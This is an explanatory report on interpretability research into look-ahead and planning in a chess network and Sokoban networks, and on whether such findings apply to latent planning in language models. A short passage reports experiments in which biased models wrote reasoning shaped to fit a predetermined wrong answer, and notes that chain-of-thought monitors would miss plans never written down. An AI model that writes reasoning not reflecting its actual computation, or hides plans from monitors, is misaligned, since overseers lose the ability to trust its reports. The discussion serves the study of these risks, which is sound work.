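# Do findings of look-ahead in game-playing networks carry over to planning inside large language models?

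## What would count as planning inside a neural network?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out which later actions it makes possible and where they lead. Classical AI treats this as a search for a sequence of actions that runs from the current state to a goal. Neuroscience and reinforcement learning (training by reward) use closely related notions, as Bush, Chung and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Anyone can inspect how a traditional chess engine plans, because programmers wrote its search. The engine generates continuations, scores the positions at the end of them and plays the move with the best prospects.

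Neural networks contain no written planning procedure. Training adjusts their weights until the outputs are good, and researchers must then work out what procedure the network has learned. In some networks trained on chess or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, researchers have found internal representations of future moves that help select the current one. Planning is harder to identify in large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and write it one small piece at a time. A finished couplet could reflect a plan inside the network or just a long run of good local guesses, and researchers can't tell which from the couplet alone.

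### How a transformer computes

Nearly all language models are transformers, and so is the chess network. A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives a short account). One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

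Each token occupies a position, and each position has a running vector that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel and call the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token. A stack of layers then updates it, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it scores how relevant the other positions are and brings in a weighted mixture of what they hold. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Both parts read from the stream and add their results to it, so that

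$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what attention added and $f_i^{l}$ is what the MLP added. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into the probabilities for the next token.

Because layers add to the stream, information stays there until a later layer removes it. The stream also has spare capacity, and Elhage and colleagues believe that part of it is often reserved for tokens other than the current one. The design therefore allows the vector at the end of a line of verse to represent a word ten tokens ahead, but only experiments can show whether training makes it do so.

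*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network's token positions are the 64 squares of the board, and attention runs between them in both directions. The network takes a board as input and outputs a probability for every legal move. After the opponent replies, it receives the new board as a fresh input. Any use it makes of the move after next must therefore happen within one pass of 15 layers, and its output covers only the present move.

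A language model writes one token per pass and adds it to the text that the next pass reads. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention at each position reads only that position and the ones before it. Later passes can therefore read the vectors that earlier passes computed. For example, the vector at the end of line one remains available while the model writes line two. This gives a language model somewhere to keep a plan between outputs, which the chess network lacks. The Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues falls in between because it is recurrent and carries an internal state from one move to the next.

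### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read particular information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A linear probe uses one vector $w_k$ per possible answer and scores answer $k$ by the product $w_k^{\top} g$, where $g$ is the activation. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not whether the network ever extracts it. A strong probe may also compute part of the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a baseline, such as a probe on an untrained copy of the network or on the raw input. Failure is also ambiguous, because a probe tests only for the format its designer chose. Bush and colleagues got poor results when they probed a Sokoban network for the action a fixed number of steps ahead, even though they could read the same network's plans square by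 square.

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by its Louvre counterpart and measures how far the answer shifts towards "Paris". Repeating this for many activations locates the ones that deal with the landmark. Copying activations from a corrupted input into a normal run tests whether they are necessary to the behaviour, while copying normal activations into a corrupted run tests whether they suffice to restore it. The two tests can give different results when an output depends on two components. If it needs both, breaking either one destroys the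 output, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but breaking only one has no effect.

Ablation sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs. It is less precise than patching because it removes everything the component carried, including general information such as the language of the prompt. A small effect from ablation is also poor evidence that a component does nothing, because backup components can compensate when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these backups and cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

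Steering adds or amplifies a direction in the activations, often a feature, which is a direction that stands for a recognisable concept. In the best-known case, researchers forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model said that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude that the model actively uses this feature to produce its output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue more cautiously that steering identifies a way to control behaviour, but that the vector may mix several concepts or work by a route the model does not normally take. The more cautious reading seems right, at least for extreme settings. Patching has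 a similar weakness when researchers swap a single direction instead of a whole activation. The swap can act through what *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a dormant direction, one that can change the output but that the two inputs do not activate differently.

No single method is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for evidence that patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on held-out examples. Published claims do not always have this support. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They count these as potential gaps because the strength of a claim often depends on how a reader interprets a verb like "encodes".

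### Three definitions of planning

Jenner and colleagues claim that the network uses look-ahead, meaning that it represents future moves in the best line of play and that these representations are crucial to its output on certain boards. They distinguish look-ahead from search, in which a player compares several lines, and they did not test for search.

Bush and colleagues require more. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Older definitions in reinforcement learning required an explicit model of the environment, but Bush and colleagues accept any means of predicting consequences. Their experiments follow this definition. They probe for concepts that could make up a plan, look for signs that the network builds and revises plans from these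 concepts, and then intervene on the plans to see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the strictest definition for language models, which has two conditions. The first, forward planning, requires that a model given $n$ tokens has a representation of some token or concept that causes it to output that token at position $n+k$, with $k>1$ to exclude the next token. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation also causes the model to write a context that licenses the planned word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from giving the right answer. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the representation does not meet the second condition. In "Someone who handles financial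 records is an accountant", the article has to be "an" because of the noun that follows, so a representation of "accountant" could meet the second condition by causing the model to write "an".

Other papers define planning slightly differently. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) define forward planning only as an earlier position encoding properties of the later word. For "successful" planning, they add a causal requirement that the intermediate words also make the goal word more likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires a representation of a future token that alters the tokens before it. This is close to backward planning but weaker, because words can change without becoming a better preparation for anything. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) bases its distinction on experimental method, separating "planning-compatible" representations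 that a probe can find from "causally active planning sites" that only patching can establish.

### Four tests

These definitions overlap enough to yield a common set of tests for games and text.

| Test | What an experiment has to show | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A probe can read a later step from the activations before the network takes that step | Presupposed by all three definitions |
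| Use | Altering the representation alters the output in the way its content predicts | Jenner and colleagues; Bush and colleagues; Hanna and Ameisen's forward planning |
| Preparation | The representation changes earlier steps so that they fit the later one | Hanna and Ameisen's backward planning |
| Comparison | The network represents alternative continuations, and its choice depends on how they compare | Search in the sense of Jenner and colleagues; in part, the evaluation condition of Bush and colleagues |

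The match in the last row is loose, because an agent could evaluate a plan without having an alternative to it. For example, it could form one plan, discover that a wall blocks it and repair it.

Decoding is by far the easiest test to pass, and Hanna and Ameisen show why passing it is not enough to establish planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe applied when it writes 4 could correctly predict that 10 will come three steps later. But the model only needs to add two to the last number, so it doesn't have to compute anything about 10. The probe succeeds because the sequence is regular, so whatever determines the current output also determines the later ones. Ordinary text and games also have a good deal of this regularity.

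Use and preparation are hard to tell apart in a policy network because its only output is the present move. If a representation of a later move affects that output, it affects an earlier step. The two can be distinguished in a language model because the model also writes the later word, and a representation can determine that word without changing the words before it. A causal result from chess is therefore stronger evidence of preparation than the same kind of result from text, where an experimenter also has to check the words in between.

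### A knight sacrifice and a couplet

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their puzzles with a position in which White has only one winning move. The knight moves to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook mates on h4. The knight move seems to lose a piece for nothing if it is judged only by the position right after it.

If a probe can decode "rook to h4" from the network's activations on the starting board, the network meets the decoding criterion. But the move may be decodable for another reason, such as h4 being a good square for a rook in most similar positions. The knight sacrifice could also come from a memorised pattern of knight, rook and king, without the network representing the mate. To test this, the experimenter makes a second board with one small change that spoils the mate, then copies only the activation at h4 from that board into the pass on the original. If the preference for the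 knight move drops sharply, the network was using information stored on a square that the knight never visits. To link the effect to preparation, the experimenter can block the routes that carry information about the consequences of a rook on h4 to other squares. The preference for the sacrifice should then weaken, since the mate was its only justification.

All this could be true of a network that follows one line to its end and never considers another. To count as comparing lines, the network would also have to represent a quieter first move and what follows it, and its choice between the two lines would have to shift when an intervention makes one of them better or worse.

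Now take an invented couplet:

> The lamp burned low, the clock struck ten,
> The fox crept back into its den.

If a probe at the end of the first line predicts "den", this may show only that the model has registered the sound of "ten" and that few words fit it. To test whether the model uses the representation of "den", the experimenter suppresses it at that point, or steers towards "pen", and checks the last word of the next line. If steering works, the model may change only the last word, as in "The fox crept back into its pen", or it may write "The clerk reached slowly for his pen". Both lines show forward planning. The clerk's line also shows backward planning, because its new subject and verb lead up to the new ending.

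Readers can judge one pair of lines by eye, but a study of thousands needs a measure. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model complete what remains. If the second line was written to end in "den", the model should complete "The fox crept back into its" with "den" far more often than it does lines written for other rhymes. If it does not, the line was not written to lead to that word, and the model may have picked the rhyme only on reaching the end. Hanna and Ameisen report this pattern in Qwen-3 models.

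A probe might find both "den" and "pen" at the end of line one, but this would be little evidence that the model compares them, because every language model assigns probabilities to many words at once, and every policy network does the same for moves. Search would require the model to work out, to some extent, what line each rhyme permits, and to choose on that basis.

### Plans in the activations and plans on the page

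Many language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. A model may list three possible moves, reject two and play the third. It then compares the alternatives in the text, and may need very little planning within any single forward pass. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is part of the output and implicit when it lies in the hidden activations. Hanna and Ameisen call the implicit kind latent planning.

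Latent planning happens within a forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers, so the computation available for each token is fixed. When a model writes out its plan, each token adds another forward pass, and the text serves as memory. A language model's success on a puzzle after a page of reasoning is therefore not evidence that it resembles the chess network, which cannot write out intermediate steps.

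A model that writes out a plan may also have a latent one. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote reasoning that led to it. They interpret this as the model having the answer before it wrote the reasoning and shaping the reasoning to fit, which would amount to forward and backward planning across a whole chain of thought. Hanna and Ameisen give this possibility as a reason to study latent planning, because people who monitor a model for hidden aims by reading what it writes would miss a plan that it never writes down.

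## What has been found inside a chess network?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. In competition, Leela combines the network with a tree search that explores possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the policy network alone. The network is strong even without the search that generated its training data. A slightly smaller version, playing with one forward pass per move, reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

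### The network and the puzzles

The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model. Each of the 64 squares has its own residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head scores the squares' relevance to one another in its own way. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, each setting how much information one square takes in from another. The input also includes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, so the network does not have to learn the pieces' moves from scratch.

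At the output, the network scores a move using only the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, an experimenter would know where to look for information about a move the network has not yet played.

In this research, each player's turn counts as one move. In the knight sacrifice from the previous section, the first move is knight to g6, the second is the pawn's capture on g6, and the third is rook to h4. The player who makes the first move therefore also makes the third, fifth and seventh.

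Many chess positions need no look-ahead, because a simple rule such as "take the undefended queen" gives the right move. To find positions that probably do need it, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They also discarded it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, since there is no reason to expect Leela to represent a solution it does not find. Finally, they required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, because otherwise nobody could predict the third move from the starting board. This left 22,500 puzzles.

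Jenner and colleagues also used the small network to choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept variants that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly lowered the small network's score for it. Such a variant spoils the tactic without making the first move look worse on the surface, so patching from it should isolate what Leela computes but the small network does not.

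### Information on the third move's square

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move. In the early layers, the square where the two boards differ had the largest effect, because the network has not yet moved the difference elsewhere. In the late layers, the first move's landing square had the largest effect, because the output stage uses that square to score the move. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the winning move's log odds by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

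Log odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the move. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, so a loss of 1.88 leaves it with

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13%. The same loss would take a move from 90% to 58%. A loss of 0.55 would take a move from 50% to only 37%.

The altered board changes facts about the present as well as the future. If the alteration places a black bishop where it guards h4, the vector at h4 may record only that Black now guards the square, and patching would copy that record. Even then, the safety of h4 should hardly affect a knight move to g6 unless the network connects that move with something that can happen on h4 later. Patching h4 does not show what that later event is or how the information gets from h4 to g6.

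### How the information reaches the first move

When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, L12H12, the twelfth head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention entry was the one that moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this entry, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing this entry had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together.

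Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. They also looked for heads that compute the consequences of a later move. By inspecting the attention patterns of the network's 360 heads, they identified 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would then attack.

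To test this, they blocked the flow of information out of the third move's landing square, but only in heads matching the piece that moves there. They left open the route back to the square the piece came from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose solution continues past the third move, leaving consequences to work out. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong piece, or blocking the flow from a random square, had little effect. These controls matter because the piece-movement heads presumably also have simpler functions, such as registering which pieces attack which on the current board, and disrupting those functions in general should have had an effect in the controls too.

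These routes matter more in some positions than in others. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Only 47% of puzzles in the original collection have this pattern, so the selection strongly favoured sacrifices. Most of the effects were weaker on puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. For L12H12 the result reversed: removing the 4,095 other entries did more damage than removing the one that links the third move to the first.

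*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed up by sorting puzzles by which moves share a landing square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also contributed more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, carried information from later to earlier moves mainly in longer lines without mate.

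The same patterns recur further into a line. If the third and fourth moves share a landing square and the fifth goes elsewhere, L12H12 tends to carry information back from the fifth move's square. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network has learned a general mechanism it can apply at different distances. The evidence supports some reuse, though a few move patterns do not fit the rule. It also indicates that the mechanism is specialised by type of tactic, whereas a conventional engine applies one look-ahead procedure to every position.

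### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching and ablation results show that the third move's square matters, but they do not show that the network's activations identify the move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a probe modelled on L12H12. An attention head decides how much one square should take in from another by combining their two vectors into a score, and the probe does the same:

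$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left((h_y^{l})^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1}^{l} + c\right)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, and $h_y^{l}$ is the residual stream at square $y$ after layer $l$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ are learned in training. Given the first move's landing square, the probe scores each of the 64 squares $y$ as a candidate for the third move's landing square, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

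After layer 12, the probe correctly predicted the third move's landing square in 92% of held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would succeed less than 2% of the time, so a probe can extract some information from the board layout even when the network is untrained. Leela's learned computation accounts for the increase from 15% to 92%.

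The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line. In a quiet position with several reasonable replies, no probe could do as well. On these puzzles, the results meet three of the tests set out in the previous section. The later move can be decoded, altering the information on its square changes the output, and the output that changes is an earlier move that prepares for the later one.

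The experiments leave the algorithm largely unexplained. Jenner and colleagues could not say why patching the square of the opponent's move had no comparable effect. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. Cruz later found that probes could also read the opponent's moves, even though patching their squares had little direct effect. The network therefore appears to represent these moves and use them in some less direct way.

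### How many moves and how many lines

Cruz extended the patching and probing to longer solutions, including about 2,200 puzzles with seven moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, but the effect varied widely and almost vanished in some. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz's claim that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead" is therefore best read as an outer limit. The count includes both sides' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

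Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, since Jenner and colleagues had examined only the best one. The test requires positions with two likely first moves, each with a predictable continuation, so Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave a probability of at least 30% to each first move and at least 70% to the reply and the follow-up in each line. The two first moves and the two third moves also had to land on four different squares, so that patching could separate their effects. These and other conditions reduced more than four million puzzles to 609.

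When Cruz patched the square of the third move in either of the two lines, the odds of the other line's first move often rose. The test of comparison requires this kind of shift, in which damage to the later part of one line moves the choice towards the other. L12H12 seemed to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, without mixing the two.

Leela could produce this result without directly comparing the two lines. It could score them in parallel, and because the output stage makes the probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, anything that lowers the score of B's first move automatically raises the probability of A's. This is still a modest form of search, since the network represents two continuations and its choice depends on which scores better. A conventional engine also uses what it has found so far to decide which line to examine next, and nothing in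 Cruz's results indicates that Leela's network does that. The evidence is also thin, because the effects were smaller than in the single-line puzzles and the groups that Cruz analysed contained between 36 and 111 positions each. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Jenner and colleagues ran all their single-line experiments on puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied what happens inside the same network, which they put at about 95 million parameters, when it plays the wrong move. They used a logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations to the output stage as if the later layers added nothing. This gives a full set of move probabilities after every layer, and each set can be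 used to choose moves as a separate player. In a tournament between these players, strength rose slowly through the middle of the network, to a rating of 1082 after layer 10. It then climbed to 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 at the output.

The lens also showed that in many puzzles the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They selected puzzles in nearly the same way as Jenner and colleagues, including requiring Leela to play the rest of the solution correctly after the first move was made for it. This gave them 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

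In one forgotten puzzle, capturing on f1 with the queen forces mate in two. Leela's probability for the capture is 88% after layer 12, 31% at the second-to-last layer and 6% at the output, where the most probable move is a queen retreat to c8. A second output estimates who will win. When the researchers ran the network on the boards that would result from each move, this output gave a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and about a 99% chance of losing after the retreat. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move more highly than the position after Leela's own choice.

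In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead still raised the probability of the correct move, though not enough for the network to play it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles to test whether look-ahead failed there and the intermediate layers had found the right move by a shallow rule, such as a preference for checks. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles. In the queen example, zeroing the L12H12 entry from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

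It is less certain how often the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 entry removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other entries. When they also cut the corresponding entry in another head, L13H3, the figure rose from 29.9% to 44.4%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since information can travel by other routes. But in some of the puzzles, simpler cues may have been enough to put the move first even though look-ahead was present.

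A preference for safe moves seems to displace the solution. In 87% of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela's output replaces the correct move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture. Sandmann and colleagues traced this preference through the network using the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older conventional engine. These terms score properties such as the safety of one's own king and the opponent's threats. The network favoured moves that create threats in its earlier layers and shifted towards moves that reduce danger in its last layers.

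To counteract the shift, they then steered the network's activations at the second-to-last layer. They used ordinary positions to calculate the direction that most strongly affects how much the network favours moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

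This is good evidence that caution in the last layers contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering only uncovers a suppressed answer. The same intervention solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to recover. Many puzzle solutions are sacrifices, so any push towards attacking play should help with some of them. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how the network implements its caution.

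Training does not appear to reward the wrong moves. On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that produces Leela's training targets put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. More likely, caution helps in most games, and the network also applies it in the rare positions where it does harm. Overall, the network plays far better with the last layer than without it.

A network can thus contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still not act on its result. The forgotten puzzles pass the test of use, because altering the look-ahead changes the probability of the correct move in the expected direction. But look-ahead is only one of the influences that together determine which move Leela plays. Predicting from L12H12 that Leela will play every mate the head represents would be wrong in thousands of positions. Judging by the move alone can also mislead, since an observer who saw only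 the queen retreat to c8 would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the mate.

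## What has been found inside Sokoban networks?

Unlike the chess network, a recurrent Sokoban network keeps its activations from one move to the next. Researchers can therefore decode a route for every box and follow how those routes change before the network makes its first push.

### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, and wins by getting every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Most levels in this research have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. They are graded unfiltered, medium or hard, and the medium and hard grades consist of levels that earlier networks failed to solve.

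*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network used in most of this work. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, and each of its three layers holds a vector of 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates each square by applying small grids of weights, called convolution kernels, to that square and its eight neighbours. It uses the same kernels everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, which makes nine layers of computation per move. Each run is called a tick. The hidden state then carries over to the next move.

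The network learned through model-free reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step. Nobody gave it the rules or trained it to predict the next position, and its architecture contains no search procedure. It still solved 99% of unfiltered test levels, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence and 84% for an agent designed to simulate future moves.

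Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. When they tested the DRC on levels with seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5%. It also solved about 5% more medium levels when it had to wait a few steps before its first move, whereas a simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting. A planner should show both results, but a network that had learned many good rules of thumb might show them too.

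### A plan laid out on the board

To look for a plan inside the network, Bush and colleagues trained a DRC of the same shape and probed it for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. Each concept labels every square up, down, left, right or never. Across the whole board, the labels trace a path for the agent and a route for each box.

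Their main probe, called a 1×1 probe, sees only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer and predicts that square's label. Since the correct label is usually "never", a probe that always gave this answer would be highly accurate and useless. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by macro F1. For each label,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and $R$ is the share of the squares with that label that it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels, so the rare directions count as much as "never".

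Probes for the agent's approach scored 0.80, 0.86 and 0.85 in the three layers, and probes for box pushes scored 0.87, 0.93 and 0.87. Baseline probes given only the raw input at the same square scored 0.23 and 0.25 respectively. These baselines are easy to beat, because the input at one square contains little information about the walls and boxes around it. Baselines given a 3 × 3 patch of the board reached 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the scores of probes given a single square of the network's activations.

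### How the plan grows

Bush and colleagues then decoded the box routes after successive ticks on levels they had designed by hand. Some routes grew from a box towards a target, while others grew backwards from a target until they reached a box. Several routes could grow during the same tick.

The decoded plans also changed when they contained a mistake. In one level, the network first represented the shortest route for a box, down a corridor. Following that route would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and within a few ticks a longer route replaced it. In other levels, the plan initially routed two boxes to the same target, then rerouted one of them to a different target. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels.

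These are selected examples, so they do not establish how often the network corrects a plan. A more systematic test used 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. In each level, one box and its target lie at the far end of a corridor, and a second target lies at the entrance with a box next to it. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. With corridors two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. With corridors of 14 squares, it needed three extra steps of waiting to solve at least half. In the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded, the agent's planned path grew backwards from the far end, and the planned first push changed once that path reached the entrance. This meets the report's test of preparation because a requirement many moves away alters the first push.

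### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the network uses these representations, Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector for a label to the activations at a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the layer's activation at square $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for label $k$. They built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for one box. They then added the vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

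| Success rate of the intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The experimenters marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. The plans decoded afterwards show that it did, which suggests that the vectors changed the whole plan rather than just forcing one step. However, the levels were easy and offered only two routes.

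Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test by probing their DRC on the hard levels. The network has 1.29 million parameters, just over a hundredth as many as Leela. Their probe for box directions scored an F1 of 86.4% and could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Using the probe to make the network push a box in a chosen direction worked in 49.3% of cases on average. Some attempts failed because the chosen push would have trapped the box, and the network rarely made such pushes even under intervention. The success rate rose to 82.5% when an intervention counted as successful if it could produce any of the three alternative directions.

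For the agent's direction, the corresponding rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%, far below those Bush and colleagues found. The two tests differ, since one offers the network a choice between two prepared routes and the other tries to change a move at an arbitrary point in a difficult level. The box routes also seem to form the core of the plan, with the agent's path largely following from them. After the experimenters stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

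### Extra thinking time

In a thinking step, experimenters show the network the same position again without carrying out its move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the solve rate by 4.7%, and that the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16. During these steps, the decoded box routes became longer and more accurate. In levels the network solved only with thinking steps, its usual mistake without them was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra steps thus gave the network time to plan beyond that harmful first push.

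Bush and colleagues found the same improvement in decoded plans over 15 extra ticks. They also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million training steps. The network began to benefit reliably from thinking steps at about the time probes could decode the two concepts well. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that extra time helps by improving the plan.

The trained network also gains extra time on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. When a cycle began, the decoded plan was worse than at comparable moments in other games (an F1 of 51% versus 68%), and it then improved faster than usual. Making the network take six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early cycles.

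Another experiment suggests that most of the cycles are not accidents, though a few may be. The researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The network then stood still more often, but the total number of steps it spent standing or circling stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning had apparently favored circling because the extra ticks prevented serious mistakes.

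### From probes to weights

A probe can reveal a plan without explaining how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the same network builds its plans by examining its weights. They treated each of its 96 channels, 32 in each layer, as a separate map of the board. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, high values mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in particular directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can store two different pushes that will happen from the same square at different times.

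To check the classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Group size alone does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

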